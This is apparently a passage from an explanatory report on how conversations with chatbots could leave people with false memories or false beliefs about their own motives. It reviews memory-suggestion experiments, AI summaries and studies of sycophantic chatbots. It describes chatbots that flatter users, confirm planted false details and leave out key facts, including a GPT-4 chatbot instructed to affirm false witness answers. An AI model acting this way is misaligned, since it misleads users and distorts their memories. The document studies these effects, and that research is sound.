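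Personality scores also describe what someone is like, whereas Nora wants to know why she left. A model might correctly conclude from her messages that she is unusually sensitive to criticism. That would make fear of judgment a more likely motive, since sensitive people probably leave critical managers more often. But she was presumably just as sensitive during the months she stayed, and her commute had doubled shortly before she left.

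## Experiments on suggestion, AI and memory

A person who asks herself why she resigned has to answer largely from memory, so anything that changes her memories can change her answer. Psychologists have been distorting volunteers' memories since the 1970s, first with questions and stories and more recently with chatbots. The chatbot experiments are the clearest evidence that a conversation with AI can leave people with false beliefs, although these beliefs are about things like robbers and road signs, not their own motives.

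### How a question can change a memory

In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" than when it used "hit". A week later, 32% of those who had heard "smashed" said they had seen broken glass, though there was none in the film, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit".

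Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns followed this in 1978 by showing people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. Some people saw a stop sign and others a yield sign (a "give way" sign in Britain), and a later question mentioned either the right sign or the wrong one. In one experiment, 75% picked the correct slide after an accurate question and 41% after a misleading one. The series had 1,242 participants, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). False information had a larger effect when it came just before the test than straight after the slides, presumably because the memory had faded by then. Nora's memory may also have faded by the time her chatbot made its suggestion, three months after she resigned.

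These results don't prove that the question overwrote a memory. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out that some people would never have noticed the sign, and would choose the one the question had mentioned. When McCloskey and Zaragoza changed the final test so that people chose between what they had seen and something new, misled people did about as well as everyone else. Later studies found some damage to the original memory too, but much of the effect seems to come from people filling gaps in their memory. Filling gaps is also the better comparison for Nora, who has no clear record of why she left.

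### Whole events and imagined actions

In their 1995 "lost in the mall" study, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to plant a memory of a whole childhood event. They gave 24 people four short stories about their own childhoods, based on information from a relative. Three were true, and the fourth was an invented account of getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five and being rescued by an elderly stranger. After two interviews, six people (25%) still said they remembered the invented event fully or partly. In a larger 2023 replication by Gillian Murphy and colleagues, the figure was 35%, according to *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024).

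The percentage depends on what counts as a memory. Someone who says "I sort of remember a shop, and being frightened" has recalled something, but perhaps not the event in the story. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin re-examined the replication and argued that many of the people counted had recalled few of the suggested details. They also thought some might have been describing a real occasion of getting lost. Small children get lost in shops, so a relative's word that it never happened is weaker evidence than a film.

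One way to reduce the disagreement is to apply the same standard to several studies, as Alan Scoboria and colleagues did with 423 people from eight experiments that had tried to implant a memory. They classed 30.4% of cases as false memories, and in another 23% the person had accepted to some degree that the event happened. The second group matters here because Nora could believe that she fled judgment without remembering doing so. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when researchers included information about the person in the suggestion, asked them to imagine the event and didn't show them a photo of it. A chatbot would meet all three conditions if it knew about Nora's father and asked her to picture the office without showing her a photo.

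Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely to have happened, an effect called *imagination inflation*. In 1996 Maryanne Garry and colleagues asked people how likely it was that various events had happened to them as children. Two weeks later, some briefly imagined one of these events, such as tripping and breaking a window with their hand. Of those who imagined the broken window, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Critics replied that very low ratings tend to rise when people give them a second time, whatever happens in between, which is why the comparison with people who didn't imagine the event is needed.

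In 1998 Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger had people perform some simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and only hear about others, so the researchers could check what people later claimed to have done. In a later session the participants imagined some of the actions up to five times. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to say later that they had performed it. These false beliefs were about people's own actions, so this experiment is closer to false self-knowledge than the car accident experiments are. But an action like breaking a toothpick is easy to forget, and the participants had no reason to care whether they had done it.

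Elicitation interviews also ask people to picture the past, but the interviewer doesn't suggest what was in it. If a chatbot asks Nora to picture how humiliated she felt in a meeting, it has suggested that she felt humiliated.

### Giving way to a questioner

Some people accept suggestions more readily than others. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed a scale in the 1980s to measure this in police interviews.

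1. The person hears a short story about a robbery and recalls as much of it as possible, once straight away and usually again after about 50 minutes.
2. The interviewer asks 20 questions, 15 of which are misleading. The number of misleading questions the person goes along with is the *yield* score.
3. The interviewer says firmly that the person has made a number of errors, however well they did, and asks all the questions again.
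4. The number of answers that clearly change is the *shift* score. Yield and shift together give a total out of 35.

The two scores distinguish two ways of influencing a person. Someone may accept what a question assumes, or may resist at first and then give in when told they are wrong. A sycophantic chatbot shouldn't exert much influence of the second kind, because it avoids telling users they are wrong, but it can still ask questions that contain assumptions.

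The scale records what people say to an interviewer, so a high score can reflect compliance as well as belief. Gudjonsson later published a separate questionnaire to measure compliance.

### Remembering whose idea it was

The usual explanation for many of these errors is a failure of source monitoring. According to the theory that Marcia Johnson and colleagues set out in 1993, people infer where a memory came from by what it is like, because the memory doesn't specify its source. They tend to decide that an event really happened if the memory is rich in sights and sounds, and that an idea was theirs if they remember working it out.

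Both rules usually work, but each could mislead Nora. Once she has pictured a humiliating meeting in detail, she may mistake what she pictured for a memory. Because she found the example of the rewritten email herself, she may remember the effort and conclude that she came up with the whole explanation.

*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) provides unusually direct evidence for this second error. Participants came up with ideas and then elaborated on them, with or without help from an AI at each stage. A week later, they had to say where each idea had come from.

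| Who produced the idea | Who elaborated on it | Correct about the source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64.0% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 37.7% |

People did worst when the AI had helped with the idea and they had developed it alone. Nora's conversation followed the same pattern, with the chatbot proposing the motive and Nora supplying the email. Confidence fell much less than accuracy, averaging 85 when people had worked alone and 79 when the AI had helped at both stages.

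Forgetting the source of an idea doesn't make the idea false, and these participants were recalling the products of a creative task, not beliefs about themselves. The experiment supports only the last of the five steps by which a chatbot could give Nora a false belief, but it suggests that this step is common, even a week after a single session.

### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could plant false details in a witness's memory. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery at a shop. After the participants played a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

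The first group answered no questions at this stage. The second completed an online survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The third group got the same questions from a scripted "AI police chatbot", which moved on after each answer. The fourth got them from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and commented on the answers.

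Those comments are the main difference from a survey. When a participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot replied, "Your answer is correct." It repeated as fact that the robbers had dropped off a car there, added that the camera had probably recorded the car and perhaps their faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. A survey mentions the car only once, in passing.

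After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about what they had seen. The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards "yes" on one of the five false details. Almost everyone answered the same questions again a week later.

| False details that people said they had seen | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
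| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is an average of 1.8 of the five details per person, not the share of people who were misled, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it that way. The scripted chatbot's result did not differ significantly from the survey's, so the chat format by itself had little effect. Adding the comments significantly raised the figure, by about ten percentage points. This is good evidence for the fourth step in Nora's case, in which the chatbot affirms what she has found and restates it.

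Chan and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false answers, so the comments did not come from ordinary sycophancy. The chatbot could also push back against people who were right. One participant wasn't sure there had been a robber with a tattoo, and there hadn't been. "Your response does not coincide with the records we have," the chatbot answered, adding that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. The chatbot's reply is much like the third step of Gudjonsson's test, whereas a chatbot that merely flattered its users would have accepted the doubt.

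The chatbot had also confirmed correct answers to the 20 questions that weren't misleading, which may have made people trust it more, as correct guesses did for the sham brain scanner. But people who rated the chatbot as more trustworthy were not significantly more likely to form false memories. People with less experience of chatbots were more likely to form them, and so were people with more experience of AI in general. This combination is odd and needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

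The false memories from the commenting chatbot persisted for a week, as Chan and colleagues stress, but the false-memory rate nearly doubled over the same week in the group that had answered no questions before the first test. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed from about 26 points to 16. The most likely reason for the increase is that the first test introduced this group to the false details, for example by asking whether a robber had a tattoo.

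Chan and colleagues scored confidence in false memories from 0 to 3 and report an average of 1.02 with the commenting chatbot and 0.48 with no earlier questions. An answer had to score at least 1 to count as a false memory, so the 0.48 average must include zeros for people who had none. The higher average with the chatbot may therefore mean mainly that more people had a false memory, not that those who had one were more confident in it. Confidence in true memories averaged more than 2 in every group.

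Of the five tests for a clear case, the experiment does well on falsity, because the answers can be checked against the video, and on causation, because participants were assigned to groups at random. The answers also lasted at least a week. Sincerity is harder to judge. A participant who had read that the police records mentioned a tattoo might tick "yes" because she trusted the records. That could be an honest belief without being a memory, and belief is what matters when someone wants to know why she left a job.

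### Misleading chats, summaries and pictures

The same research group then compared conversation with reading. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave 180 people an article. One group did nothing further, two groups read either an honest or a misleading summary of it, and two discussed it with either an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. People given false information in either form also remembered less of the article's actual content and were less confident about it, according to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*.

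Including an honest chatbot makes this design better than the robbery experiment's, because it separates the effect of talking from the effect of false information. It is less clear why the misleading chat did more harm than the misleading summary. A chat can repeat a false detail several times and make people respond to it. Either explanation would matter for Nora, whose chatbot kept returning to "judgment". But the researchers instructed their chatbot to slip in falsehoods, as a malicious company or government might, whereas hers had no such instructions.

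Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs. After a break, participants saw the original photographs again, versions edited by AI, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions, depending on their group. Some edits added soldiers to a scene or removed signs of climate change. People who saw videos of edited photographs reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in them.

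In October 2026 several outlets reported on an MIT study of this kind as though it were new. *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence* (Leong, 2026) calls the study "recent" and credits a *Washington Post* article. The Chinese site IT之家, which summarises the same article, gives the details: 24 photographs, 200 people, and edits that added soldiers or signs of climate change. These details match the 2024 experiment, so the reports add no new evidence.

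IT之家 also mentions an experiment in which nearly half the participants remembered film remakes that don't exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. But faked videos don't reliably produce more false memories than plain text does, so Nora's chatbot could mislead her with text alone.

None of the three experiments compared the AI system with a person who asked the same questions or gave the same replies. They therefore don't show that AI's capacity to distort memory is "unprecedented", as the MIT Media Lab, where much of this work took place, describes it. Chan and colleagues cite a study that did make such a comparison, in which a social robot that gave people wrong information before a memory test influenced them about as much as a human did. The new element is that so many people can discuss their past with an AI at any hour.

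### The summary that left out the crash

Researchers planted the false information in all of these experiments. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, also looked at mistakes that AI systems make on their own. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of two animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

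Of the 20 summaries, 19 didn't mention that the car hit anyone. On average they left out about half of the central details, and 60% added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians. The sample is small and comes from two models, and summarising a video is harder than summarising what someone has typed. The omissions are still a reason to take the missing commute in Nora's story seriously, because a summary can read well and leave out the main event.

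In the memory experiment, participants watched one of the clips and returned one or two days later to read a summary, which the researchers had edited to name either the right sign or the wrong one. They then said which of the two signs they had seen. Among the 328 participants whose answers counted, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary were right, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Telling people that AI had written the summary did not protect them, according to IT之家. "Safeguards and the evidence for them" covers other kinds of warning.

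The result closely resembles the 1978 figures of 75% and 41%. An AI summary seems to affect memory much as a misleading question from a psychologist does.

SmarterArticles concludes that people had replaced part of their memory with the version they read, and points out that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss. But McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection applies here too. Suppose both groups had the same proportions of three kinds of participant. Some remembered the sign and ignored the summary. Others had no memory of the sign and relied on the summary. The rest guessed.

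Only people who relied on the summary would do better with an accurate one than with a misleading one, so their share must equal the gap between the groups, 38.8%. The other 61.2% remembered or guessed. In the misled group, they gave all the correct answers, which were 44.8% of the total. Since half of all guesses are right, 32.8% must have guessed and 28.4% must have remembered.

| Kind of participant | Share | Right after an accurate summary | Right after a misleading summary |
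|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the sign | 28.4% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Takes it from the summary | 38.8% | 38.8% | 0% |
| Guesses | 32.8% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total | 100% | 83.6% | 44.8% |

These shares reproduce both results exactly without any memory changing, but they don't prove that this is what happened. If it is, about 64% of people who read no summary should get the sign right. If 80% of them did, the misleading summary must have led some people to abandon a correct memory. Everyone in this experiment read a summary, so its results can't distinguish these possibilities. Participants were 96.6% correct on whether it was day or night, a more conspicuous detail, which makes it plausible that many had never noticed the sign.

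The misleading summaries in the experiment replaced one detail with another, but the models' most common error in the unedited summaries was leaving details out. Omissions may also affect memory. In 2007 Alexandru Cuc and colleagues found that when a speaker recalls only part of something both people know, the listener later has more trouble remembering the related parts the speaker left out. If chatbots have the same effect, each reply about the manager and the father could make the commute a little harder for Nora to recall.

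### From a road sign to a motive

These findings apply most directly to the memories Nora uses as evidence. Suppose the chatbot wrote in its summary that her manager had shouted at her, when he had only corrected her reports, and a week later she remembers him shouting. She might reasonably think this memory three times as likely to come to mind if she had quit to escape judgment as if she had quit over the commute. If she had put the probability that she quit to escape judgment at 0.2, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.43. Her reasoning is sound, but the shouting never happened, so the chatbot has changed her view of her motive through a false memory, without mentioning motives.

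It is less certain that a suggested motive works like a suggested road sign. A sign was either there or not, and some witnesses saw it clearly enough to reject the wrong one. People resist misinformation better when they notice that it clashes with what they remember. Nora has no image of her motive to compare with a suggestion, so she should find a plausible one easier to accept. But she knows far more about her months at the firm than anyone learns from a short silent video, and she cares more about the answer than the participants cared about a stranger's tattoo. She may therefore test the idea against several memories before she accepts it.

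The older studies of childhood events come closer to her situation because they concern people's own lives, but the false beliefs in those studies are about what happened, not why. The AI experiments described here all used material that participants had first seen in the laboratory or online, minutes or days before.

The percentages can't be applied to chatbot users' beliefs about their own motives. They measure how often people accepted a false detail when researchers made sure they encountered one. How often users end up believing in a false motive also depends on how often chatbots suggest one, and some of their suggestions will be true. If a chatbot suggested a false motive in one conversation out of five, and people accepted it as often as they accepted the false details of the robbery, about 7% of conversations would end with a false belief. Both assumptions are invented, and the first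 would be harder to replace with a measurement.

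## Experiments on AI advice and AI-guided self-reflection

In a direct experiment, researchers would cause people's choices, have a chatbot suggest a different motive for them, and count how many people came to believe the suggestion. Searches of preprints from mid-2025 onwards turned up no such experiment, though older or less visible work might include one. The closest is Wu's experiment with swapped chatbot replies, which misreported people's choices but didn't suggest a motive for them.

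The closest evidence comes from studies in which people talked to an AI about their own conflicts, opinions or habits, or let it write for them.

### Conflicts discussed with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The 11 models they tested sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

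The researchers then ran three experiments. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of that person's actions. The third used conflicts from participants' own lives.

1. Each participant recalled a real conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. About half of the people recruited had no such conflict and left the study.
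2. They discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work, the researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". They told the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".
3. Participants rated how right or wrong they had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of themselves.

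| Experiment | Participants | Difference in how right people felt | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | -1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | -1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | -0.49 |

Each difference is the average after approval minus the average after disapproval. The effect also appeared in people's letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

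The live experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's stance can change how people judge their own past behaviour, but weaker evidence that the agreeable chatbot misled anyone. The published percentages imply average ratings of about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of this difference came from the agreeable chatbot raising ratings and how much from the disapproving one lowering them. They note that people often read neutral replies as approval.

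The researchers also didn't know who had been in the right, because they had deliberately chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict and heard only one side. Some participants may have behaved well and then felt guilty because a chatbot was instructed to condemn them. They too would have formed a false belief about themselves, which a sycophantic chatbot would have prevented.

The researchers collected the ratings right after the chat and then told participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned. The experiment therefore can't show how long the change would have lasted.

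### Being right and knowing why

"I acted reasonably" is a belief about one's own conduct, but not always about one's motives. Nora could be certain that she was right to resign without knowing why she did it.

People's judgments of their actions are often connected to their beliefs about their motives, though. Suppose Nora left a colleague off the list for her farewell dinner. The decision was reasonable if she made it because the table seated only eight, but petty if she made it because she envied the colleague's promotion. If a chatbot calls the decision reasonable, the size of the table becomes the more natural explanation because it fits that verdict. Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants why they had acted as they did, so the idea that approval changes people's beliefs about their motives in this way is still a guess.

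*Knowing oneself with and through AI*, a philosophical article from 2025, describes a similar step. In its hypothetical example, someone tells Claude about an uncomfortable conversation at work, and Claude tells them how brave they were. This praise also interprets what happened, and the person might not have thought of it that way.

In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This is the same kind of omission as the missing commute in Nora's summary.

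Participants also described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. In the experiment where replies were labelled as human or AI, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and the label made no significant difference.

Some people turn to chatbots because they expect objectivity. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, mostly in China, who had asked AI for help with relationships. One participant, Carina, said her friends and family would back her unconditionally, but she wanted an objective answer and "only AI can give me that". She may be right about her friends. Cheng and colleagues' findings don't rule that out, because they compared chatbots with Reddit users and advice columnists, who have no friendship to protect. But if Carina's chatbot agrees with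 her as readily as her friends do, she is more likely to mistake its support than theirs for an objective answer.

### When agreeable advice brought people closer together

The models described under "Theory: how a conversation could produce a false belief about a motive" predict that sycophancy will push people further towards what they already think. The largest experiment on choices, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite. In it, 1,500 people each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

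The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected people to move further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect but still didn't push people further apart than having no chat.

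This probably happened because the chatbot told people something useful despite its bias. Choices converged more when it gave more opposing arguments and stated more facts. They did not converge more when it asked more questions or when people chatted for longer, so extra reflection doesn't seem to be the reason.

This study is the best evidence that an agreeable chatbot doesn't necessarily entrench its users' views, and it includes a no-AI comparison, which Cheng and colleagues lacked. But its chatbot could provide relevant facts, while Nora's has few beyond those she supplied. If facts protected the participants, Nora has much less protection.

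The results on confidence are also less reassuring for her. People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. Their accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, so some of the added confidence was justified. But they also became more confident about their preferences, where the researchers had no correct answer to check against.

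### Accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic. First, a simulated user pushed each version towards wrong answers on factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first got 81.9% right, the one without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

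They then randomly assigned each of 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions. One question was whether a four-day working week should become standard. Participants gave their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each discussion. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their minds, but those who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three versions, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

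The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions. The drop in confidence isn't necessarily an improvement, because a person can lose confidence in a sound opinion. Losing some confidence would probably help someone like Nora, who may be too sure of one explanation, but she might like the chatbot less for it.

People seem to dislike getting less agreement than usual from a chatbot, but they don't seem to want more than usual. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a disapproving one. However, neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary chatbot, and in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, extra sycophancy made the chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable.

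In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with an AI that took a randomly assigned side. They rated the AI as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their view. If the same is true of personal questions, Nora will find a chatbot most convincing when it offers the explanation she already suspects.

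### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant whose text suggestions, unknown to them, favoured one side. Their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises later experiments with biased autocomplete. The experiments found that most people were unaware of the influence and that warnings didn't reduce it. Suggestions that appeared while people were writing also changed attitudes more than the same text presented for reading.

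Writing might have this effect for two well-known reasons. People partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written in favour of social media may conclude that she likes it. People who adapt a message for an audience also tend to remember the subject as they described it. Either process could affect beliefs about one's own motives. If a journalling app completed Nora's sentence "I left because" with "I felt judged", and she accepted the words to save typing, she might later read them in her diary and believe that was why she left.

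Nobody has tested that example, and it may be harder to change someone's view of her own resignation than her view of social media. The finding about warnings may not hold everywhere either. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning beforehand helped people resist a chatbot that tried to change their minds. A warning may work better against a visible speaker than against suggestions for the next few words of one's own sentence. "Safeguards and the evidence for them" covers warnings in more detail.

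### A neutral conversation that changed how people described themselves

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can influence people without taking a side. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas in turn. In one, a person had to choose between taking a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

Of the participants, 150 could first discuss the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend a decision or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same considerations.

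After each dilemma, participants read 19 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The main score was a simple difference:

personal focus = average rating of seven descriptions about one's own interests − average rating of ten about relations with others

Suppose Nora averages 4.0 on the first group of items and 4.3 on the second. Her score is -0.3, so she describes herself as slightly more concerned with other people. In each of the three chatbot groups, the average score rose 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the reading group. A rise of that size would bring Nora's score to about zero or just above. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. How much people liked the chatbot didn't predict how much their scores changed.

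The participants' new answers weren't necessarily false, because what matters most to a person can vary with the situation. The chatbots' words may not have caused the change, since people who chatted also spent longer thinking about the dilemma. The practical risk is that people may act on priorities that would have faded by the next day. For example, someone might ask a chatbot what she really wants from her career and reply to a job offer ten minutes later.

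Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to shift people's moral judgments changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. They also cite Jingshu Li and colleagues, who found that after talking to a chatbot with a particular personality, people described their own personality as closer to the chatbot's. This is closer to false self-knowledge than a change in political opinion is, but it concerns what people are like, not why they did something.

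### When AI rewrites a personal account

A therapist may use *cognitive reframing* to help a client replace a harsh interpretation with a more constructive one. Several apps now automate this. When someone types "I'm a complete failure for missing that deadline", the app offers something like "It was a setback, but it's an opportunity to learn."

Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, studied how people feel when they read an AI's rewrite of their own account. In the summer of 2024, 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o identified the thoughts and feelings in each account, challenged unhelpful patterns of thinking and rewrote the account in a more balanced way. It was instructed to keep the person's style. Participants then highlighted, crossed out or edited parts of the new version while explaining their reactions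 aloud.

Most participants felt less negative emotion afterwards, but they also felt that the new text was less their own. On average, they found it closer to the person they wanted to be and less true to the person they were at the time. Some thought it reflected and confirmed what they felt. Others saw it as another version of themselves, which could be motivating or alienating. Still others treated it as advice from an outsider.

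The people who felt "this isn't me" had good reason to, because an AI had written the words. It is uncertain whether they would still feel that way a week later. *The AI Memory Gap* found that people often forgot which ideas had come from an AI, especially when they had developed those ideas without its help. Yang and colleagues held a single session, so they couldn't see whether anyone later remembered the rewritten account as their own.

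The second reaction seems most likely to lead to false self-knowledge, because people accept a flattering motive more easily if it belongs to the person they hope to be. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) studied chatbots that imitate their users. Many participants felt that the chatbot's recommendations closely matched what they would do themselves (one remarked, "I do give the best advice after all!"), which made them more open to its advice.

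Nobody checked whether the rewritten accounts were accurate, and accuracy isn't really the aim of reframing. Calling a missed deadline "an opportunity to learn" may help someone face the next deadline, but it doesn't explain why she missed the last one.

### Coaching, counselling and health

AI-guided self-reflection can help people. In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) report that the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot showed promising effects on symptoms. Participants felt about as strong a bond with the chatbot as patients do with a human therapist. However, clinicians reviewed every message for safety. Bockting and colleagues also describe the wider evidence as limited by small samples, short follow-ups and inconsistent measures.

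Chatbots can also strengthen people's intention to change. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), people who were undecided about improving their diet talked to either a basic chatbot or one that used counselling techniques. Both chatbots immediately raised people's intention to change, and the counselling chatbot raised it substantially more. But people's knowledge about diet and their views of the risks, benefits and obstacles hardly changed.

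*Bloom* (2025) compares an exercise programme with and without an AI coach. Self-reported activity rose by about the same amount in both groups.

| Average change during the programme | With AI coach | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported activity (minutes weighted by effort) | +334 | +346 |
| Belief that one's activity is adequate | +1.21 | +0.76 |
| Confidence in one's ability to be active | -0.01 | +0.02 |
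| Perceived barriers to being active | -0.24 | -0.27 |

In the second row, people with the coach came to think better of how active they were, although they reported no greater increase in activity than the other group. Individuals varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also be healthy, if they had been too hard on themselves. But it is another reason to measure beliefs and behaviour separately, as the sham scanner experiment did.

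Kollerup and colleagues found a similar risk when people used AI to reflect on their health. Such reflection raised people's belief in their ability to manage but could also give them unjustified confidence, according to *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self. A person who feels more capable may look after herself better or may stop asking questions she still needs to ask.

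Some studies of reflection tools couldn't have tested accuracy. The 18 students who tried the wellbeing companion in *Designing KRIYA* (2026) worked with hypothetical data, so its explanations were about an invented person's week. The students still benefited. Several described moments when curiosity replaced self-criticism, and explanations of ups and downs in the data made these feel less like personal failure.

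None of the outcomes reported for these tools shows whether users came to understand themselves more accurately. It is unclear whether any trial of AI journalling has measured this. Researchers mostly ask whether people feel better, intend to change or like the tool, and a false explanation could improve all three. The barriers score in *Bloom* comes closest because it covers people's reasons for not exercising, but it records only the reasons they give. A man who blames a lack of time but actually avoids the gym because he feels watched there would get the same score as a man who really has no time.

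## Cases from therapy and from everyday chatbot use

In recovered-memory therapy, some people spent months or years with a therapist working out why they were unhappy, and came away with memories of events that had probably never happened. This is the best-documented case of guided reflection going wrong, but researchers often couldn't check what had really happened. The same is true of most reports about chatbots.

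### Recovered-memory therapy

The therapy flourished in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. Its practitioners believed in *repression*, the idea that the mind can shut a traumatic memory out of awareness because it is too painful. They also thought therapy could bring the memory back accurately. If a depressed client said that nothing terrible had happened to her as a child, a therapist could take her denial as a sign of repression rather than as evidence against the theory.

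*In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* (Radcliffe and Patihis, 2025) reports that therapists tried to recover memories with hypnosis, drugs, dream analysis, long rumination and plain instructions to remember. They also used guided imagery, in which a client pictures scenes with the therapist's help, much as people do in experiments on imagination inflation. Some clients recovered memories of satanic abuse, torture and murder.

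Lynn Price Gondolf was one of the first people to publicly retract a memory of abuse that she had formed in therapy. Her case is described in *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2025), a review of 17 articles about people who retracted such memories. She saw a therapist about an eating disorder and mentioned that her uncle had repeatedly raped her as a child. The therapist thought her symptoms were too severe to be explained by that alone, and kept suggesting that her parents had abused her as well, until Gondolf believed it. Years later, after seeing another therapist and joining a drug rehabilitation programme, she began to concentrate on the present and realised that her parents had not abused her. Her first therapist had added a false cause to a true one, which is harder to notice than a wholly invented story.

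### What people said after withdrawing their memories

Researchers call people like Gondolf *retractors*. In Harold Lief and Janet Fetkewicz's 1995 survey of 40 retractors, 37 said their memories had emerged in therapy. Thirty-three said the therapist had suggested abuse before they remembered any. Twenty-eight had read *The Courage to Heal*, a self-help book that described supposed symptoms of repressed abuse. In an earlier study of 20 retractors, 19 had recovered their memories in therapy and one had recovered hers after reading the same book.

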